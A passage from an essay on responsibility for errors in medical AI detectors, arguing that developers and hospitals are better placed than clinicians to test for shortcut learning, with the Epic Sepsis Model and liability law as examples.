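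The developer could have found the shortcut before selling the system. Developers know which hospitals supplied the training images, and they can edit scans or collect new ones to test for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how carmakers may know their system's limits while making drivers accept responsibility through terms and conditions. Responsibility then falls on people who don't understand the risk, which the tracing condition is meant to prevent.

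A hospital can test a detector on its own past scans before using it, observe how its doctors respond to the detector's mistakes, and monitor the results afterwards. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not have worked out these figures because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. A shortcut may not have caused the model's errors, but clinicians would have found one just as hard to detect.

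Regulators can decide when testing has to happen. According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. This leaves part of the checking to clinicians during treatment. Jabbour's results are evidence against relying on that check, and she recommends looking for biased behaviour before deployment.

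The clinician can only check the patient in front of her. Todd and Tognazzini thought it unfair to blame Tony for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. It is also unfair to blame a clinician who sees a high probability of pneumonia but cannot know that it reflects the patient's age. A heatmap centred on the bones gives her a clue, but the trial suggests that many clinicians cannot use it. Blame is easier to justify if she ignored a laboratory result that plainly contradicted the detector.

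The law does not yet give clinicians clear guidance. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy these systems. This seems right when those organisations could have run the test and the clinician could not.

Responsibility is harder to assign if a correlate of the disease stops predicting it only after deployment, for instance because the hospital buys a new scanner. Tests before deployment might not have revealed the problem, so the developer may have done nothing wrong. But the hospital knows it has changed scanners, and it can repeat the test before its doctors rely on the detector again.
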